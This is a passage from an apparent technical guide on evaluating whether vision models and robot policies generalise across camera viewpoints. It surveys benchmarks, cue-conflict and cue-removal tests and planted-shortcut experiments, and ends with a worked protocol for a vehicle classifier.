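Testers often evaluate vision-language models without training them, so a "new" view is new only relative to another image in the question. In *PROGRESSLM*, the model receives a series of pictures showing a robot completing a task, then a single picture from partway through, and estimates what percentage of the task is complete. This single picture comes from either the same camera as the series or a different one. The benchmark measures the error of the estimates and how well they order the pictures (rank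 correlation multiplied by 100).

| Model | Error, same view | Error, new view | Order, same view | Order, new view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.6 | 20.5 | 89.4 | 89.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.8 | 21.1 | 84.1 | 89.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 15.9 | 21.9 | 88.3 | 77.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 16.8 | 30.9 | 83.9 | 50.7 |
| Intern3.5-VL-38B | 27.6 | 38.1 | 74.8 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 29.2 | 33.4 | 43.0 | 28.9 |
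| ProgressLM-3B | 10.3 | 15.2 | 93.5 | 88.8 |

GPT-5's estimates became less accurate with a new camera, but it ordered the pictures just as well. Qwen2.5-VL-72B became much worse at ordering them. A benchmark that reported only accuracy or only ordering would give a misleading comparison of the two models.

The researchers trained ProgressLM-3B from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, reducing its error on new views by more than half. The gap between same and new views fell from 14.1 to 4.7 points for ordering but rose slightly for error, from 4.2 to 4.9, although the researchers describe the gap as smaller. ProgressLM-3B also wrongly declined to give an estimate for 11.7% of the pictures from new views, compared with 0.1% from the same view.

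Frey's landscape test from September 2026 covers newer models and uses places generated for the test. It shows that larger models don't necessarily handle new views better. Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5-VL models, accuracy rose from 30% to 75% from the studied viewpoint but fell from 29% to 20% from new ones. Another model in the family stayed below chance with six different sets of instructions, including one to imagine the scene from above.

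GPT-5.6 Luna did much better when the scenes were easier to tell apart. From new viewpoints, it recognised 15% of places with one landmark and 75% of places with six, though the places with more landmarks also differed more in layout. Frey notes that pretraining may have included similar computer-generated scenes, so this kind of image may be familiar to the model even when the landscapes are new.

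Other tests from 2026 measure whether models can combine several views. This is a different skill from recognising an object from a side absent from the model's training, and a model could be good at either one and still fail at the other. In *OneScene-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 counted objects correctly 70.0% of the time when the photographs largely showed the same things, but 38.5% when it had to combine information from different views. This ability seems to be improving quickly. On a task with real-world images in *MultiView-Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 7% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 51%.

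### Testing a system and testing a training method

Whether exposure to the test views in pretraining is a problem depends on what the tester wants to know. A company installing a bus classifier beside a road needs to know whether it works from the roadside, and it doesn't matter if it works because pretraining included side views. A researcher who claims that a training method produces features that carry over to new views needs to know how well the method works when pretraining excludes those views.

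The company mainly needs test images that resemble those the classifier will receive and that weren't themselves in the pretraining data. Images from a public benchmark may have been in that data. The company can usually avoid this problem by taking a few hundred new photographs from the planned camera position, without knowing anything about the pretraining.

*G³VLA* (2026) includes a test of this kind for robots. The researchers re-rendered 500 demonstrations from 16 camera positions, trained two policies on them, and tested both from eight other positions. The baseline, a pretrained policy called π₀, succeeded 86.1% of the time from the trained positions and 80.6% from the new ones. The G³VLA policy succeeded 89.1% and 87.0% of the time, respectively. Someone choosing between the two for that simulated task can use these figures directly, even without knowing where the policies' abilities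 came from.

The figures are weaker evidence that G³VLA's training method is better at producing features that transfer across views. G³VLA was also trained with guidance from another pretrained network, π³X, so some of its smaller drop may reflect views in π³X's training data.

Starting every method from the same pretrained network removes one difference between them, but pretraining can still affect the comparison. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) reports that accuracy on the held-out condition rose as researchers froze more layers of an ImageNet-pretrained network, so that training on the new task changed less of it. A method can therefore appear to generalise well because it preserves what the network learned in pretraining, even if it adds nothing else.

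### Training from scratch with controlled views

The only way to know that a view is new to the whole system is to control all the training data. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) lists training from scratch among the proposed solutions to test data leaking into the training sets of foundation models. Training from scratch is also the closest equivalent to experiments that raise chicks with a single object.

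*Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations* (Cooper, Harari and colleagues, 2021) shows what such a study involves. Each network learned to identify 50 individual objects, such as particular airplanes. Between 10 and 40 of the objects appeared in training from every orientation, and the rest appeared only from a narrow range. The researchers then tested the network on the restricted objects in every orientation outside that range. Each training set had 200,000 rendered images, and the researchers repeated each experiment five times with a different choice of objects.

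Accuracy on the new orientations rose when more objects appeared from every side, even though the total number of images stayed the same. But the improvement was mainly for orientations that looked like a familiar picture rotated on the page. Cooper and colleagues measured how close a turn comes to this with:

E = |c · e|

Here c is the unit vector in the direction the camera points, and e is the unit vector along the axis of the turn. If the object turns around the camera's line of sight, c and e are the same and E is 1. If a bus turns from front to side before a camera at street level, the axis is vertical, the camera points horizontally, and E is 0. A formula that combined E with the size of the turn and the similarity of the object's outline predicted the pattern of accuracy well, with correlations above 0.8. Experience with other objects therefore helped least with turns from front to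 side.

The main limitation is scale. A university laboratory can manage two hundred thousand images, but LAION-400M, a public collection used to train versions of CLIP, is about 2,000 times larger. Results from small networks and centred objects under fixed lighting may not hold for a foundation model. They can show what a training method does in a controlled setting, but not what a particular commercial model has learned.

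### Making new objects

When retraining is impossible, the tester can make objects that didn't exist when the model was trained. *Scale and translation-invariance for novel objects in human vision* explains why by distinguishing example-based invariance, which comes from having seen an object from several viewpoints, from intrinsic invariance, which comes from the underlying representation and also applies to unfamiliar objects. Intrinsic invariance may still result from earlier learning.

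A newly designed bus only partly solves the problem, since it will look much like existing buses from the side. Invented shapes are better, provided that the tester trains the readout to tell them apart from one view and tests it from another. Success would show that the model's features generalize across views for objects that could not have been in its training data. It wouldn't show that they would do so if the model had never been trained on images of other objects from different views.

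Rendering takes little work once the tester has the three-dimensional models, but renderings look different from photographs. Leinberger found that accuracy was significantly lower on renderings than on natural photographs. The same-view and cross-view images should therefore both be renderings, or the tester may mistake the effect of rendering for an effect of viewpoint. Building physical objects and photographing them avoids this problem but costs more.

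### Searching the pretraining data

If the training collection is public, the tester can search it for the held-out view. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) shows a way to do this, although it studies picture styles and image similarity, not viewpoint. The researchers used CLIP's own features to measure how similar the images in LAION were to those in standard test sets. Retraining CLIP without the most similar images hurt performance more than retraining it without dissimilar or random ones.

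The procedure needs both the search of the training data and the retraining. Finding 50,000 side views of buses would prove that the model had seen such views, but not that they raised its score. Retraining without them would show their effect, but it requires another full training run. A fair comparison would also need a second run with the same number of other images removed, so that both runs use the same amount of data.

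Viewpoint makes the search harder. A good encoder gives similar features to front and side views of a bus, so a similarity search will return buses from every angle. The tester would need a separate program to estimate the angle in each photograph, and that program's mistakes would leave some side views undetected. If the training data is private, only the developer can search it.

### Comparing with an untrained network

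The easiest check is to attach the same readout to a copy of the network with random weights, because even an untrained network can contain units that respond selectively to some objects. Cheon, Baek and Paik (2022), in *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks*, gave an AlexNet with random weights images of nine kinds of object and looked for units that responded more strongly to one kind than to the others. Out of 43,264 units in the layer they examined, they found several hundred each for toilets, sofas and monitors, but far fewer for the other six.

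When the objects were rotated, the toilet units kept their preference over an average range of about 105°, wider than the range over which the raw images remained similar. Some units responded to only one view, while others combined inputs from units with different preferred views. These units all arose from random connections, so finding view-tolerant units in a pretrained network doesn't show that pretraining produced them.

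A comparison of trained and untrained networks should measure accuracy as well as the similarity of responses across views. A network that responded identically to every image would look perfectly invariant but could not tell a bus from a truck. Trained networks usually have an advantage. In the chick simulations by Pandey and colleagues, untrained transformers did worst, and accuracy rose with the number of training images.

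If a readout of the pretrained network scores 90% on side views of buses and a readout of the untrained network scores 62%, pretraining accounts for the 28-point difference. The gain could have come from training on side views of buses, from training on side views of other vehicles, or from better detection of edges and textures. Only retraining the network without some of those side views would show which.

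## Adding tests that set the concept against the shortcut

Changing the viewpoint tests only the cues that change with it. To find out whether a classifier relies on red paint, the tester has to change the paint. A conflict test makes the paint suggest the wrong class, and a removal test takes the paint away. A tester who controls the training can also add a cue to the training images and check whether the classifier learns to rely on it.

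### Crossing tasks and cues

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, give a formal definition of the conflict test. They studied instruction-following robot policies built on vision-language models. Call the instructed task T and an irrelevant visual cue, such as the camera position, Z. Tasks and cues that occurred together in training swap partners in the test:

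training: (T_A, Z_A) and (T_B, Z_B)

test: (T_A, Z_B) and (T_B, Z_A)

On the crossed pairs, a policy that follows the cue rather than the instruction will do the wrong task. Gerigk and colleagues therefore report a shortcut rate beside the success rate, which is the share of all crossed trials in which the policy attempts the task that belongs to the cue. No trial can count towards both rates. If they add up to less than 100%, the policy failed the remaining trials in some other way.

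In one experiment, a simulated robot had to fetch a bowl from one of two places. During training, each task had its own camera position. A trial counted as shortcut use if the gripper first closed nearer to the wrong place than to the right one.

| Policy | Success, trained pairs | Success, crossed pairs | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀ | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| π₀.₅ | 66% | 0% | 100% |
| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% |
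| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |

All four policies did very badly on the crossed pairs, but not all for the same reason. π₀ reached for the place associated with the camera position in nearly every trial, while SmolVLA never did, so SmolVLA's failures did not come from this shortcut. Success rates alone can't distinguish these cases, so it is also necessary to measure how often each policy reaches for the place associated with the camera position.

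The strength of the cue matters too. On a real robot, the color of a cup indicated which of two targets to put it on, and a variant of SmolVLA followed the color in 17.5% of crossed trials. When a blue towel in the background also indicated the task, the variant followed the cues in every crossed trial. These figures come from one trained copy per condition, with 20 trials for each pairing, but they suggest that a model can respond weakly to one cue and still respond strongly to several that agree.

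A linear readout can show that a cue is present in a network's features, but not that the network uses it, so a tester still needs the conflict test. Gerigk and colleagues developed a training method that discourages policies from using visual cues, and it cut π₀'s shortcut rate from 99% to 0%. Readouts could still predict from the image features which task an image had been paired with in training, even though that information no longer determined what the robot did.

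### Robot datasets in which the view reveals the task

Camera position is a realistic cue because of how researchers assemble robot datasets. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examined Open X-Embodiment, which combines recordings that many groups made separately. Only 165 of the 182,158 tasks in the collections analysed appeared in more than one collection. The background or camera angle can therefore reveal which collection a scene resembles, which narrows down the task. In one simulated test, the researchers told three policies trained on this dataset to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different collection.

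Xing and colleagues measure how much an irrelevant factor v, such as the view, reveals about a relevant one u, such as the task:

Ī(u, v) = 2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

Here H is the entropy of a factor, the average number of bits needed to specify it, and I is the number of bits that one factor reveals about the other. Suppose two equally large collections share no tasks and no views, and that tasks and views are unrelated within each. The formula then becomes:

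Ī = 4 / (C + 4)

where C is the sum of the four entropies (tasks and views in each collection). If each collection has one task and one view, C is 0 and Ī is 1, so the view gives the task away completely. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common views, each entropy is 2 bits, C is 8 and Ī falls to 1/3. The view still reveals which four of the eight tasks are possible. Variety within each collection weakens the cue, but removing it takes overlap between them.

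They tested this on a real robot arm. They fine-tuned π₀ on 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, all filmed by the left camera, and 20 of putting a snack bag there, all filmed by the right camera. Both bags were on the table every time. Then they swapped the cameras and ran 10 trials per condition. People watched the videos and scored each trial 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for an ambiguous one and 0 for an attempt to follow the instruction.

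| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| The two original tasks | 0.6 | 20% |
| Plus a third object filmed by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| Plus generated images from the other camera's position | 0.15 | 55% |

The samples are small, and a score of 0.6 doesn't mean that 60% of trials were shortcuts, since some may have been ambiguous. Adding the third object also added training data, which could account for part of the rise in success. The drop in the shortcut score to zero is still notable, because the new recordings never showed either original task from the other camera.

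Adding viewpoints can also make a model generalize worse if each task or class has its own. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints in a simulation from 2 to 10 by giving each task different ones, MiniVLA's success on new pairings of task and viewpoint dropped to zero. Filming buses from five angles and trucks from five others would create the same problem for a classifier, which could use the angle to tell them apart.

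In both robot studies the cue was usually the viewpoint itself, so holding out combinations of task and view was already a conflict test. But when the cue is paint, the tester needs buses in truck colors and trucks in bus colors, seen from the new side.

### Two categories in one image

The best-known conflict test of image classifiers, from 2019, uses images that combine the shape of one category with the texture of another. Networks trained on ImageNet often named the texture, while people more often named the shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports several problems with the images and the scoring. In some images, one cue obscures the other. For example, an elephant's texture makes the shape of a keyboard unrecognisable.

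The usual score is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers. A model that names the shape 8% of the time and the texture 2% of the time gets the same score as one that names them 80% and 20% of the time, although the first rarely names either. Restricting the possible answers distorts the score further. When convolutional networks could choose from all their categories, they named the shape in 4% of images and the texture in 21% on average. With a short list of categories, the figures were 20% and 30%. Calculated from these averages, the score would be 16% with all categories and 40% with the short list.

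A tester should let the classifier choose from all its usual answers and report what share follow the concept, what share follow the cue, and what share follow neither. It also helps to check that people can recognise the concept in the conflict images. If they can't, the classifier may have followed the cue because the images contained no other usable information.

### Taking a cue away

Conflict tests show which cue a classifier follows when two cues point to different labels, but not how much it relies on either cue in ordinary images. Removal tests are meant to measure that reliance.

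Ratan Murty and Arun (2017), in *Effect of silhouetting and inversion on view invariance*, removed image detail as well as changing the view. They recorded from 126 neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of four monkeys, an area important for recognising objects, while showing them 24 objects, each in profile and turned by about 45°. They trained a linear readout to identify the objects from one view and tested it on the other. With 24 objects, chance was 4.2%. They repeated this with silhouettes, which keep the outline and remove everything inside it, and with upside-down images.

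| Images | Cross-view accuracy |
|---|---|
| Normal | 25% |
| Silhouettes | 18% |
| Upside down | 21% |

The drop was significant for silhouettes but not for upside-down images. Same-view accuracy didn't differ significantly between the three image types, so the silhouettes were not simply harder to tell apart. Silhouettes kept about two thirds of the above-chance accuracy, (18 − 4.2) / (25 − 4.2), so outlines alone seem to support much of the generalization across views.

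The features behind the missing third are harder to identify. Silhouetting removes surface markings, which could be a view-stable cue, but it also removes shading and internal parts that reveal an object's three-dimensional shape. Ratan Murty and Arun suggest that a deer's shape is still evident from its silhouette, unlike a fly's. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives another example of the problem. A classifier may recognise a swan by its head and fail when the head is masked, although the neck and wings are still visible. That classifier has learned too little about swans, but the head is a real feature of a swan rather than a shortcut.

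The readout in the monkey study was also trained on silhouettes before it was tested on them, so the test shows how much information outlines can provide. To learn whether an existing classifier uses what is inside the outline, the tester has to alter the test images without changing the classifier.

Comparing the effects of removing different cues is difficult, because one alteration may do more damage than another. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found that a standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces. They concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, objected that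 shuffling may simply destroy more of the information that separates the categories. They measured this damage with a fixed set of simple image features:

damage = 1 − J(altered) / J(original)

J is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. At similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which suggests they relied on texture instead of shape.

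Matching the damage may not fully explain the reversal. Jiang and colleagues also replaced shuffling with warping, and four of the five networks did worse under blur even at one pair of unmatched settings. Either way, the answer depends on how the tester removes the cue. Color may be easier to handle. Every network lost less accuracy with grayscale images than with blurring or warping, and the convolutional networks kept 91% of their accuracy on average. A vehicle classifier that lost far more accuracy in grayscale than these networks did would be a strong candidate for a conflict test on paint color.

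Masks can cause errors of their own. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a network correctly labelled "tumor". When the researchers blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the network's answer changed to "healthy", although the tumor was still visible. They measure this effect by comparing how often the network gives each answer on original images and on randomly masked ones. If covering random patches makes a vehicle classifier answer "truck" much more often, a tester who sees a similar change after covering a badge can't attribute it to the loss of the badge.

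Masking an equal area elsewhere in the image is therefore a useful control. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) includes this control and reports that, with a finer grid, random masking sometimes lowered accuracy more than targeted masking did. With a vision transformer, the tester can partly avoid the problem by skipping masked patches instead of blacking them out. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows masked images that ResNet-50 misclassified but transformers classified correctly when they skipped the masked patches.

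Removing a cue can also make a model's reliance on it look smaller than a conflict test would. In one experiment in *What is Missing?* (2026), a network trained with an artificial cue scored 93% when the cue was present as in training. Its score fell to 82% when the researchers removed the cue and to 41% when they reversed it. A classifier that has learned both the concept and the cue can use the concept when the cue is absent, but may still follow the cue when the two conflict.

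### Planting a shortcut

Planting a cue makes the comparison cleaner because the tester knows exactly what the cue is and can use the original images as a control. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) put a white 4×4-pixel patch into every training image, at a location that depended on the category. They then tested each network on images with and without the patch.

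Accuracy was nearly perfect with the patch and much lower without it. The gap was smallest for convolutional networks and largest for vision transformers with positional encodings, which mark where each part of the image lies. Multilayer perceptrons, in which every first-layer unit receives every pixel, fell in between. Higher learning rates widened the gap. The results for transformers without positional encodings are unclear. The summary describes these models as making almost no use of the real image features, while the results section places them close to convolutional networks.

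The ranking may depend more on how the networks handle location than on how they handle shortcuts in general. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, which makes the position of a patch harder to use. A toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) fits this explanation. In its training images, stars appeared in two quarters of the picture and moons in the other two. A fully connected network classified every training image correctly but only 51% of the test images, while a convolutional network scored 100% on both. Neither experiment suggests that convolutional networks would resist a color cue such as paint.

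The planted patch also predicted the category perfectly, and the images came from simple collections, such as handwritten digits and small photographs. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (Suhail and Sethi, 2025), a longer version of the study, leaves natural shortcuts to future work. A planted-shortcut test shows what a kind of network tends to learn from a given cue, so it can't show which cues an existing classifier already uses.

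A tester can also check the cross-viewpoint test itself by adding a small sticker to every bus in the training images, somewhere visible from both the front and the side, and training a new copy of the classifier. If the copy does well on side views with the sticker but badly on side views without it, the tester has shown that the cross-viewpoint test alone would miss such a cue.

### A protocol for one classifier

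1. List the suspected cues. Look through the training images, ask how the photographer collected them, and examine the classifier's errors. A conflict test covers only the cues on this list, so it is worth adding an automated search such as the one in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*.
2. Sort the cues into view-bound and view-stable by counting how often each one agrees with the label in each view.
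3. For each view-stable cue, collect conflict images from both the trained and the held-out view. Use every mismatched pairing of category and cue equally often, and don't let other listed cues predict the category in these images.
4. Set the floor and ceiling as for an ordinary cross-viewpoint test, and add a classifier that receives only the suspected cue.
5. Write down the number of images and the decision rule before running anything.
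6. Run the test once and report every cell, with confidence intervals.

Real photographs make the best conflict images. If the tester has to repaint vehicles with software, they should also repaint some in their original color. A drop in accuracy on those would show that the editing itself causes errors.

Suppose a classifier trained on front views sorts vehicles into buses, trucks and vans. In the training set, 90% of buses are red, 90% of trucks are white and 90% of vans are blue. A tester suspects three cues: paint, the manufacturer's badge and the background. Paint matches the vehicle type as often in the side views as in the training set, so it is view-stable. The badge is invisible from the side, so it is view-bound. Every photograph shows the same stretch of road, which rules out the background.

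Paint is the remaining factor to cross with viewpoint. From each view, the tester photographs 600 ordinary vehicles, keeping the same mix of colors, and 600 vehicles with mismatched paint. With three categories, the classifier's answer on a conflict image can match the vehicle, the paint or neither. If the image shows a white bus, "truck" matches the paint and "van" matches neither.

Chance accuracy is 33%. A classifier given only the paint color scores 90% on ordinary side views. The ceiling on the conflict images is 92%, the score of a network trained on side views in which paint doesn't predict the vehicle type. The conflict images therefore contain enough information to identify the vehicles.

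The tester writes down a rule for interpreting the results. If significantly more conflict answers follow the paint than the vehicle type, the tester will report that paint usually decides the answer when the two disagree. If at least 85% of answers follow the vehicle type and at most 5% follow the paint, the tester will report that paint has little influence. Any other result counts as mixed.

| View | Accuracy, ordinary images | Conflict: follows vehicle type | Conflict: follows paint | Conflict: neither |
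|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 93% | 40% | 57% | 3% |
| Side | 90% | 30% | 65% | 5% |

The 3-point drop is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of significant, so the joint table of chance and drop tests would give "tolerance or invariance likely". That verdict is fair in that the classifier's answers do carry over to the side view. But its score is no evidence that it recognises vehicle types from the side, because the paint-only classifier also scores 90%.

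On the side-view conflict images, 390 answers follow the paint and 180 follow the vehicle type. The difference is 35 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 28 to 42. Under the rule, the tester reports that paint usually decides the answer when the two conflict.

The classifier has still learned something other than paint that distinguishes the vehicles. If it used only paint, the 210 answers that didn't follow the paint should have split about evenly between the right type and the remaining one, because the tester used every mismatched pairing equally often. Instead, 180 were right and 30 wrong. This doesn't prove that the classifier uses passenger windows or cargo doors, because a cue that isn't on the list, such as lettering on the side, would produce the same right answers.

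The shares, 65% for paint and 30% for vehicle type, show only which cue more often determines the classifier's answer on these images. Muddy paint or larger windows might change the result, so the shares don't measure how much the classifier relies on each cue overall.

On conflict images, the share of answers that follow the vehicle type falls by 10 points from front to side views, compared with 3 points on ordinary images. Paint was probably hiding part of the effect of viewpoint in the ordinary images. The badge may still have helped from the front, which could explain some of the 10-point fall. Covering the badge in the front-view conflict images would show how much.

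For the company, the practical question is how many vehicles will have misleading paint. The ordinary score of 90% combines about 97% accuracy on vehicles whose paint matches with 30% on those whose paint does not. If q is the share with misleading paint, then:

expected accuracy = 0.97 × (1 − q) + 0.30 × q

When 10% of the vehicles have misleading paint, this gives the original 90% accuracy. If half did, accuracy would fall to about 63%, and if color were unrelated to vehicle type, it would fall to about 52%. The company could reasonably use the classifier for a fleet whose colors won't change, if it can tolerate mistakes on most of the exceptions. Before using the classifier in another city, the company should test it on that city's vehicles.
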